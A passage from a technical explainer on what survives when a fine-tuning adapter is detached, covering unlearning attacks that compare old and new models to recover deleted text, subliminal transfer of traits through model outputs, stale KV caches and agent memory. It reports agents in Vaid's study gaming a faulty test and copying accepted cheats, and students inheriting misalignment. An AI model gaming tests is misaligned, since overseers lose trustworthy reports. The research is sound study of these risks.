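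Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used the same idea to recover deleted text. For each possible next token, they start from the new model's log-probability and move it in the direction of the old model's, going past the old model:

score = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

When w is above 1, this exaggerates whatever the deleted data had contributed. Suppose a sentence about a patient can end in three ways, and w is 2. The score for each ending then corresponds to p_old²/p_new, and the last column shows these values rescaled to add up to 1.

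| Next word | Old model | New model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| flu | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The old model alone would have answered "flu", but the comparison picks out "asthma", whose probability fell most after the deletion. Wu and colleagues also exclude words to which the old model assigned extremely low probability, because these can otherwise score highly by chance.

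They fine-tuned models on a dataset, then fine-tuned the original base again without a tenth of it, which is exact unlearning of the fine-tuning data. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and tried to reproduce the second half word for word. On MUSE, a standard unlearning benchmark, the success rates were:

| Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
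| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

The new version alone reveals almost nothing, so the unlearning worked as defined. For Llama2-7B, the attacker could have recovered most of the same text from the old version alone, and comparing the two versions added about 5 points. For Phi-1.5, the comparison more than doubled the recovery rate. Comparing versions helped less when the old model had trained for longer and memorised more of the text.

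Deletion can also make the data that stays in the model easier to identify. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) warns that people who request a deletion can often query the model before and after it, which helps them infer what other data the model was trained on. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses predictions from before and after deletion to sort examples into deleted, retained and never seen, and also finds a greater risk for the retained data.

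Detaching an adapter creates the same pair of models. Anyone who downloaded a published adapter can switch it on and off and compare the outputs indefinitely. With a hosted assistant, an attacker must have saved the old model's probabilities before the adapter was detached. Wu and colleagues' attack uses the probabilities of individual tokens, so an operator can make it harder by returning only text, but this doesn't help against anyone who already has the old weights.

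## When later data depends on what the model showed

An observer who has only the new version of a model, with no old version to compare it to, can sometimes work out what data a company deleted, even if the company retrained from scratch on the remaining data. This can happen when people saw the old model's outputs and reacted to them. For example, if a model reveals that a certain person is in its training data, others from the same group may ask the company to delete their records too. Researchers call such requests adaptive. The records that remain then depend on what the old model revealed.

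### A sum that reveals a deleted record

In an example from *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023), a company publishes the sum of three numbers, each from a different person. The database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, those with positive numbers do.

| | If the middle record is −1 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
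| Published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Records deleted | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |
| New sum | 2 | −2 |

The company recomputes the sum from the one remaining record, which is exactly what retraining would do. But an observer who knows how people react, and sees only the new sum, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, because that record determined which of the other two stayed.

A deleted value can also remain in the data because other people copied it earlier. Suppose five people enter 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the company publishes the median, 30. The people with 20 and 40 change their entries to 30. When the owner of the original 30 then replaces it with 45, the median is still 30. Chourasia and Shah prove that in a large database, if ten randomly chosen people copy the median in this way, there is at least a 99.6% probability that the median stays the same after its original owner deletes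 it.

Both examples are contrived, because everyone reacts by a fixed rule that the observer knows. Real people react less predictably, which should make the trace fainter.

### How adaptive requests defeat SISA

Two years earlier, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that adaptive requests also break the guarantee of SISA, which trains separate models on random shards of the data. They model the users as an "update requester", a procedure that receives everything the company has published so far and selects the next record to add or delete. A nonadaptive requester doesn't use what the company publishes, so all its requests could be fixed in advance.

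A method satisfies (α, β, γ)-unlearning if the following holds for every dataset, every requester and every step. With a probability of at least 1 − γ over the requests, every set E of possible models satisfies

Pr[unlearned model is in E] ≤ e^α × Pr[retrained model is in E] + β

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, an outcome with a 10% chance under retraining has at most about a 12% chance under unlearning. SISA achieves zero for all three numbers against nonadaptive requesters.

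SISA can fail when deletion requests depend on the model's answers. Suppose a dataset contains 300 examples, each stored twice, and SISA splits the 600 copies at random into three shards. Each shard's model memorises only its own examples, and the system needs two of the three models to agree. It answers correctly for the roughly 200 examples whose copies are in different shards. A requester sees which answers are correct and deletes those 200 examples. The remaining 100 each have both copies in one shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would split the data again and get about 67 of them right.

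Gupta and colleagues tried a more realistic attack on three image datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with two or six shards. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label. The attacker then deleted the images that seemed to be in half of the shards and checked whether the models for those shards had become less accurate than the others. After full retraining, those models would be less accurate half the time, because the new split would be random. With SISA, the rate differed from one half on all three datasets.

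Their remedy is differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing any one item of its input changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Engineers usually achieve this by adding random noise, which hides the effect of each item.

Here the protection applies to the random choices made in training, such as the seeds that assign examples to shards, rather than to the customers' data. If the published answers reveal almost nothing about how the examples were split, people's requests can't depend much on the split, so it remains nearly as good as a fresh one. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a method with a guarantee against nonadaptive requests also has a slightly weaker guarantee against adaptive ones.

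This protection wears out as the system answers questions. Under their formula, the company has to retrain everything after about

ε² / (8 × ε′² × ln(1/δ))

answers, where ε′ is the privacy limit for a single answer. With ε = 0.5, δ = one in a million and ε′ = 0.001, that is about 2,260 answers, or roughly one day's conversations at the online shop. An answer with so low a limit is also close to random unless thousands of models vote. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise was enough to stop the attack at a modest cost in accuracy, though a different attack might still have worked.

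### Whether retraining is the right comparison

Gupta and colleagues still judge a method by how closely it matches retraining. Chourasia and Shah reject that comparison, because the company in the sum example matches retraining perfectly but reveals the deleted record. Hiding the random choices wouldn't help there, since computing a sum involves no randomness.

They propose comparing the new model with the output of a procedure that never sees the deleted record or any request it influenced. To meet this definition, they require a method to be stateless, keeping nothing between releases except the current database and the published model. They also require differential privacy for the records that people haven't deleted. This limits how much anyone can learn about a record from the published models, and therefore how much later requests can depend on it. The guarantee weakens with every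 earlier release that people have seen.

Chourasia and Shah also prove that some such privacy is necessary. A test's advantage is how much more often it gives a positive result when a record is present than when it isn't. If tests can distinguish two databases with an advantage of 0.5 both before and after a deletion, people's reactions can make the deleted record detectable from the new release with an advantage of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

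The case for statelessness holds even without adaptive requests. Suppose a service publishes the same count every day with noise of about ±10, and a cached total still includes a deleted record, making the count 1 too high. The noise hides the error in a single release, but averaging 10,000 releases reduces the noise to about ±0.1 and reveals the error. In the example Chourasia and Shah use for their proof, the error at the j-th release is proportional to 1/j. It shrinks too fast for an observer to become certain, even with unlimited releases, so a constant error supports their conclusion better.

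Their definition may be too strict. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it rules out exact sums and even a public message board. After Alice asks for deletion, Bob may ask too if her post mentioned him, and Charlie may if it didn't. The next deletion then reveals something about Alice's post, and the board's operator can't prevent that.

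They agree that matching retraining isn't enough, but for a different reason, which is that it can expose people who never asked for deletion. For example, suppose the published median of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is 5. If the owner of the 9 has it deleted, the median of the remaining four, taking the lower of the middle two, is 3, which is somebody else's entry. For one specially built task, they show that an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time.

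*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives a more permissive definition. After a deletion, the company's data may depend on the deleted record only through effects the record had already had on other people. If Bob copied Alice's post onto the board before she deleted it, the company may keep Bob's copy. The company in the sum example would also meet this definition, because the remaining person decided for themselves to stay.

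Like Godin and Lamontagne's definition, this one suits personal data but excuses traces that the never-happened standard counts.

### Random deletions are a poor test

Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting randomly chosen examples. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) examines how much more damage people could do if they chose their deletion requests in response to each new model or coordinated with one another. It calls coordinated requests "collective" and assumes that the requesters want to make the model as inaccurate as possible.

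One theoretical analysis assumes that the data contains groups of identical examples and that the model loses accuracy only when every example in a group is deleted. Suppose there are two groups of roughly equal size, and the requesters can delete half of the expected total. Each group then has about a 50% chance of being small enough to delete completely. Requesters who coordinate know which group is smaller, so they fail only if both groups are too large, and they succeed about 75% of the time. Individuals have to guess which group to delete and succeed about 50% of the time, so coordination makes success 1.5 times as likely.

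In another example, reacting to new models helped individuals by at least 6.4%. If the company retrains from scratch, reacting doesn't help the best possible collective requesters, because these requesters know the whole dataset and can plan every deletion in advance.

The experiments seem to contradict this. Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them, retraining along the way. In one strategy, they deleted the images with the highest estimated Shapley values, which measure how much each image contributes to accuracy.

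| How the requester chose images | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By Shapley value, ranked once | 81.6% |
| By Shapley value, ranked again as images were deleted | 62.7% |

But ranking by Shapley value is a shortcut that can miss the best set of deletions, and updating the ranking corrects some of its mistakes. Requesters who had all the data could run these updates privately before making any request, so the drop to 62.7% shows the value of recalculating more than that of seeing the company's new models. Two other strategies did use the model's behaviour, deleting images according to how well the model classified them or how easily an attacker could tell that it had trained on them. Reacting to new models made almost no difference to either strategy.

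The results come from one type of network and one dataset, and the effects were much smaller with SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method. They are still a reason to distrust tests that delete data at random, since the people who leave a real system are unlikely to be a random sample.

### What customers did while the update was attached

These theorems cover deleting records from a database, not detaching adapters, so applying them to the online shop is an inference. The mechanism looks the same, though. The refund adapter corresponds to the deleted record, and the customers who read its answers correspond to the people who reacted to the published sum.

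Suppose 600 customers asked about returning opened software during the 30 days. If the assistant had refused, perhaps a fifth of them would have closed their accounts and had their data erased. Because it said yes, only one in 50 did. On day 31 the shop holds the histories of 588 of these customers instead of 480. If its engineers train a new adapter on those histories to predict which customers stay, the new adapter will overestimate the loyalty of people who buy software, even if the engineers first delete every word the refund adapter produced.

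The update affects ratings too. Customers who were promised a refund probably rated the conversation highly, so a model trained on those ratings may learn to favor lenient answers. Corrections may be less harmful. A staff member's note that the shop doesn't take back opened software would exist only because of the update, but it would probably help the next model.

The shop can't remove these effects by restoring a backup from before day 1 and replaying the month's messages without the adapter, because customers wrote many of those messages in response to what the adapter had told them. A similar difficulty arises in recent work on repeated deletions. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, compare each new model with a history in which the deleted group never took part, but only for deletion requests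 that are independent of one another. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) allows requests to depend on earlier models. It compares whole sequences of models, because the same people may delete different records depending on which models they see. To make that comparison, the shop would need to know how its customers would have behaved without the refund adapter.

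Customers' habits can also influence data the shop collects after day 31. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models a population whose response depends on both its current state and the model in use. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the earlier paper assumed the influence of past models decays geometrically. If the customers' changed expectations faded by 10% a day, about 4% of the change would remain after another 30 days, so the shop could wait before collecting new data. The 2026 paper allows the data to depend on the full history of models in any way. In that case, no waiting period is certain to be long enough. Waiting also doesn't change the ratings and account histories already in storage.

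Differential privacy is unlikely to solve this. It can hide one customer's record because a useful model doesn't need to depend much on any single record. But to hide the whole update, the assistant would have to give nearly the same answers with or without the adapter. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an answer that the base model gives 10% of the time could appear at most about 11% of the time with the adapter on. The engineers attached the adapter to change the answers by much more than that.

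## Outputs that return as training data

After the shop's engineers detach the refund adapter, the 60,000 conversations it was used in are still queued for the next round of fine-tuning. The updated model wrote the replies in those conversations. Engineers put these replies into a training set, and a later model learns to imitate them. The set may contain example answers or preference data, in which people or programs mark the better of two answers.

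The engineers can easily find the 600 or so conversations about opened software and delete the wrong answers. But the adapter was also on for the other 59,400, and a model can pick up habits from text even when a reader sees nothing wrong with it.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, and the words appeared mostly in metaphors. This usage grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

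The Nerdy personality was partly a system prompt, instructions given to the model before each conversation. OpenAI had also trained the personality by reinforcement learning, with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which contain creature words, so the model writes those words more often during training. Engineers then reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes the words even more common.

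OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with both words, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

We would expect this if the old model's text had passed the habit on, but it isn't proof. OpenAI trained Nerdy into the same weights that produce every other response, not into an adapter, and as creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit could therefore spread directly through the weights. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may have affected it too. Training two copies of GPT-5.5, one without the creature examples, would separate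 these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Detaching an adapter stops a habit from spreading directly through the weights, but the goblin case doesn't show how much would still return through the data alone.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

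A word filter can catch only words that somebody has already noticed, and a short test can easily miss them. The post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* cites traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare models, as evidence that creature words had become more common in GPT models' output. But in the post's tests without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature starting with G, and mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure.

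### Owls in number sequences

Creature words are at least visible. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems to have nothing to do with it:

1. They prompted or fine-tuned a base model to have a trait, such as a love of owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote number sequences such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so no word about owls could get through.
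4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining sequences, and then asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite.

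Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had first removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues trained a student only on the reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

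The researchers tried to find the hidden trait by reading many examples and by asking language models to identify it, but neither approach worked reliably. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from control sequences. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

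The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This suggests that the signal consists of patterns specific to one set of weights, not hidden meanings that would affect any model.

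### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let θ0 be the shared starting weights and let the teacher's weights be θ0 + Δ. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in the direction

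JᵀJΔ

This step goes towards the teacher if its dot product with Δ is positive. The dot product is ‖JΔ‖², a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect, to first order, on the outputs the student sees.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls equals b, and its output on number prompts is 2a + b. Training the teacher raises b to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. A student trained to match this output changes a and b in proportion to their effects on it, a ratio of 2 to 1, so its first step might bring it to a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The student now has a slight preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers. In a student with a different base model, the number output might be 2a − b, and the same data would push b down.

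If training continues, the first student stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, where its number output matches the teacher's exactly. At that point it has acquired a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls. The theorem gives the direction of the first step but not how much of a trait the student ends up with.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies a whole training run in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, one per digit. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three other outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

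At 78% of the training steps, the student's update also pointed in a direction that would improve digit recognition. The average cosine between the update and that direction was only 0.0075, but the small overlaps accumulated over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

The theorem's exception, in which the outputs hardly reflect the teacher's change, also occurs in practice. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students match the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits only. A narrow network of a simple type picked up 41% of the confusion, and wider networks of the same type picked up less. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none.

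### A restored base model as the student

Detaching an adapter meets the theorem's condition exactly, because it restores the base model from which the refund adapter's training started. If the engineers then train a new adapter on the old conversations, the student starts from the same weights as the model that wrote them did. If the shop switched to another company's base model, the new model would probably not pick up any hidden signal in the conversations, but it could still learn from a sentence that says opened software is returnable.

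None of these experiments tested a rollback, and the shop's logs differ from the laboratory data in ways that probably weaken the effect. The laboratory teachers had one strong trait and wrote every training example, whereas the refund adapter has a mixture of effects, and customers wrote half of each conversation.

Whether a student acquires a trait also depends on the kind of trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, the students acquired almost none of the trait. For four animals, adding the vector to the untrained model never produced the preference, and the students of those teachers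 didn't acquire it either. Most of these teachers got their trait from a prompt, but a single vector also accounted for most of the effect with a fine-tuned teacher.

If this account is right, harmless-looking replies about delivery dates could pass on a general leniency towards customers. They are less likely to pass on the specific rule about opened software, since it is a piece of information rather than an overall tendency.

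The engineers might also test for the wrong thing. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In the replication with the panda data, training Qwen on a teacher's preference for a politician also made it less reluctant to discuss politicians at all.

Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily remove a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

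### When the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. They used adapters of different ranks to train student models on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. They trained all the students in the table with Qwen's default system prompt.

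| LoRA rank | Mentions of wolves, same prompt in the test | Mentions of wolves, no system prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect is strongest at a middling adapter rank and nearly vanishes when the test leaves out the system prompt. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. In Blank's experiments, the effect also required an adaptive optimizer, which scales each weight's updates separately.

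The effect is probably not just a LoRA artifact. The small digit networks had no adapters, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tuned the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found their strongest results. The effect also varies by model, and nobody has fully explained why. In the replication, Qwen was the most affected of three models, and Mistral's Ministral was largely unaffected. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues saw one.

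Despite these limits, the shop still has reason to worry, because its usual practice meets the conditions. It trains adapters, most likely with an adaptive optimizer, and its assistant probably runs with the same system prompt as in the training conversations. A developer that retrains all the weights of a large model on mixed data has much less reason to worry about hidden traits, though visible ones like the goblins could still spread.

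### Filtering, rewriting and dilution

Content filters don't solve the problem because they remove only what they can recognise, and the data in the owl experiments passed a strict one. Limiting the teacher to paraphrasing text from another source doesn't solve it either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers that preferred a particular animal paraphrased sentences from another model, and a judge model discarded unfaithful versions. Students still picked up a preference for dolphins or eagles, even from paraphrases of sentences that insulted the animal. Having a model with a different base do the rewriting should work better, because the wording would no longer come from the teacher.

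Evidence on dilution is mixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which subliminal transfer nearly stopped once 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait. Ordinary mixing might therefore be enough in many cases. But in the paper's own experiments, students showed the trait more often as the researchers added clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples, and students trained only on the poisoned examples learned little or none of it. An operator therefore can't assume that a small share of old replies is harmless.

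A more precise method is to find the tokens that carry the signal. Schrodi and colleagues found it mostly in "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have produced different next tokens. Ignoring those tokens when training the student largely stopped the transfer. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data in Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues' *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026).

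Finding these tokens requires comparison teachers, which a developer usually doesn't have. Weckbecker and colleagues therefore tested methods that estimate each token's influence from the gradient it produces. The best method worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, where the top-ranked tenth of the tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset. It worked less well for a preference for elephants in the same model. Dropping whole examples was less effective than masking single tokens, and in one of the three models it made almost no difference except to the preference for dogs.

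An operator who has detached an adapter may have an advantage over most, because the base model can serve as the comparison. If the shop kept the adapter file, it could run each logged reply through the base model with the adapter on and off, then mask the tokens where the results differ. None of these studies tested this on a rollback, and the masking could also remove much of the useful content in the refund replies.

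All of this is harder if nobody knows which trait to look for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) expect that a teacher's trait should affect all its output similarly, while each task teaches a different mix of skills. They fine-tune the same base separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the direction in which all the updates move the weights most consistently. Suppose three updates move the weights by 1, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 9, 3 and 3 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

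In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered the teachers' animal preferences without any labels, and removing the direction suppressed them with almost no loss on the tasks. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to amplify it and see how the model's behaviour changes. It would also struggle with a trait that the task itself requires, as leniency may be for an adapter trained to speed up refunds.

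The shop has a cruder option that needs no detection. If its logs record which adapter was on, the engineers can discard every reply from the 30 days, keep the customers' opening questions, and have the restored base model answer them again. This removes the adapter's wording from the training set, including any patterns that are hard to see. The new answers will lack whatever the refund adapter did well, and the mix of questions may still reflect what customers had heard from the old assistant.

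## Memories, caches and published text that outlast the update

Even if the shop's engineers never train another model on those 30 days of conversations, the restored model may still receive parts of them as input. Its answers depend on its input as well as its weights, and that input can include earlier turns of a conversation, notes from the memory store and pages found on the web. The server may also cache intermediate results from text it has already processed.

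### Cached keys and values

Those intermediate results come from attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so servers store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

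They do depend on the adapter. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, write the keys and values for a layer's input X as

K = X(W_K + Δ_K) and V = X(W_V + Δ_V)

where each W is a table from the base model and each Δ is the adapter's change to it.

Suppose two earlier tokens have values of −1 and +1, and a negative total makes the assistant refuse a refund. The base model's keys are 2 and 0. With a query of 1, the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the total is −0.76. The adapter changes the keys to 0 and 2, which makes the total +0.76. If the engineers detach the adapter mid-conversation but keep the cache, the base model computes the next query but still reads the adapter's keys from the cache, so the total stays at +0.76.

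An adapter can invalidate the cache without changing the keys or values directly. Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CacheReforge* that changing one layer's queries alters that layer's output, and therefore the keys and values of every later layer.

The adapter IDs in vLLM's cache labels don't prevent reuse of old cache entries if the operator merged the adapter, because the server then treats the merged model as the base. vLLM's documentation warns that the labels "do not cover the weights". An operator who unmerges an adapter while the server is running has to clear the cache or tag requests with a version number, and do the same for any external store of cached blocks.

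The damage from a stale cache varies a lot. Cao and colleagues updated an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B 32 times and then had the newest version read a cache written before the updates. The table gives F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on two question-answering datasets.

| Adapter and cache | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| After 32 updates, new cache | 16.4% | 12.8% |
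| After 32 updates, old cache | 7.0% | 8.7% |

With the old cache, the updates had practically no effect. After only four updates, though, using the old cache barely changed the model's probabilities.

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, found a much smaller effect. An adapter for school mathematics read a cache that the base model had written, so the adapter processed only the last token of each prompt and its own answer. Its GSM8K score fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. A second adapter, trained from a different random start, lost 0.8 points, well within the noise.

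The two results probably differ because the updates changed different tables. In the question-answering tests by Cao and colleagues, the updates changed only the table that produces the values, so their effect on a long prompt passes almost entirely through the cache. Rajput's adapters also changed the queries and the layer's output, which the model computes again for each new token. Neither study detached an adapter and gave its cache to the base model. But if the shop's adapter worked mainly through the values, an old cache could preserve much of its effect.

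*KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tested larger changes to the weights. When Qwen3-8B read a cache written by the model it had been fine-tuned from, its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 0.559 to 0.484, although the text was identical. With a cache from another fine-tuned version of the same model, F1 fell to 0.527.

Clearing the cache solves this problem completely, and recomputing it is fast. Rajput's base model, which has 1.7 billion weights, took 0.4 seconds to process a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Cao and colleagues' method recomputes only the layers where staleness matters most, about 5% on average, and removes 92% of the divergence. That is useful for a system that updates its adapter constantly, but after a rollback it would sacrifice the exactness that made detaching attractive to save a fraction of a second per conversation.

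Engineers can also limit how much of the cache an adapter affects. An Activated LoRA adapter switches on only after a particular phrase in the input, so the keys and values before that phrase are the same as the base model's. When the adapter is switched off, the base model can reuse them and recompute only from the phrase onwards. Li and colleagues built this into vLLM to make switching between adapters faster, but it would also reduce what an adapter leaves in the cache after it is detached.

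### The rest of the conversation

With a fresh cache, the base model rereads the same text and computes its own keys and values. Suppose a customer asked on day 29 whether opened software could be refunded, was told yes, and comes back to the same chat on day 31. The base model now reads a conversation in which the assistant has already promised a refund, and it might correct that promise or stick to it.

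*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strongly such text can affect a model whose weights never change. Vaid gave AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated by making the faulty test pass.

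Other agents worked in teams and could open a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Several of Vaid's variations resemble what the shop could do about an old conversation:

- Correcting the record. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
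- Adding a warning. When the file didn't mark the cheat as accepted, one warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the file did mark the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.
- Starting again. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then got a new problem with an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

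A restored model sees the old replies as its own, which may weaken the effect slightly. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

The effect on refund answers could be much weaker than these numbers. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass the test, so the cheat gave them a working method as well as apparent permission. The shop's assistant can always say no. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents that wrote the cheats ran on the same model as most of those that copied them, so no one has measured how a base model continues a conversation that its adapter began.

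Still, the shop has little reason to take the risk, because it can close every chat that was open on day 30 and start new ones, though customers would have to repeat some of what they had said. A note in the old chat saying that the earlier answer was wrong is less reliable, judging by Vaid's audit test.

### Raw records, summaries and embeddings

Starting a new chat doesn't help if the assistant looks up what it stored about the customer. Agent memory usually stores the same information in several forms. The raw record is the text of the conversation, and a summary is what a model writes from it, such as "Customer may return opened software." An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a stored text. When the customer asks something, the system computes an embedding of the question, finds the stored texts with the most similar embeddings, and adds those texts to the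 prompt.

Deleting the raw record leaves the summary in place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this exposes deleted information in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study from the software company Workday. They hid made-up secrets in users' messages, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", and let the system summarise the key facts. They then deleted the secrets in different ways and tried to get the agent to reveal them. The table shows how often they succeeded.

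| What they deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Raw records only | 21% | 22% |
| Raw records and summary copies | 0% | 0% |

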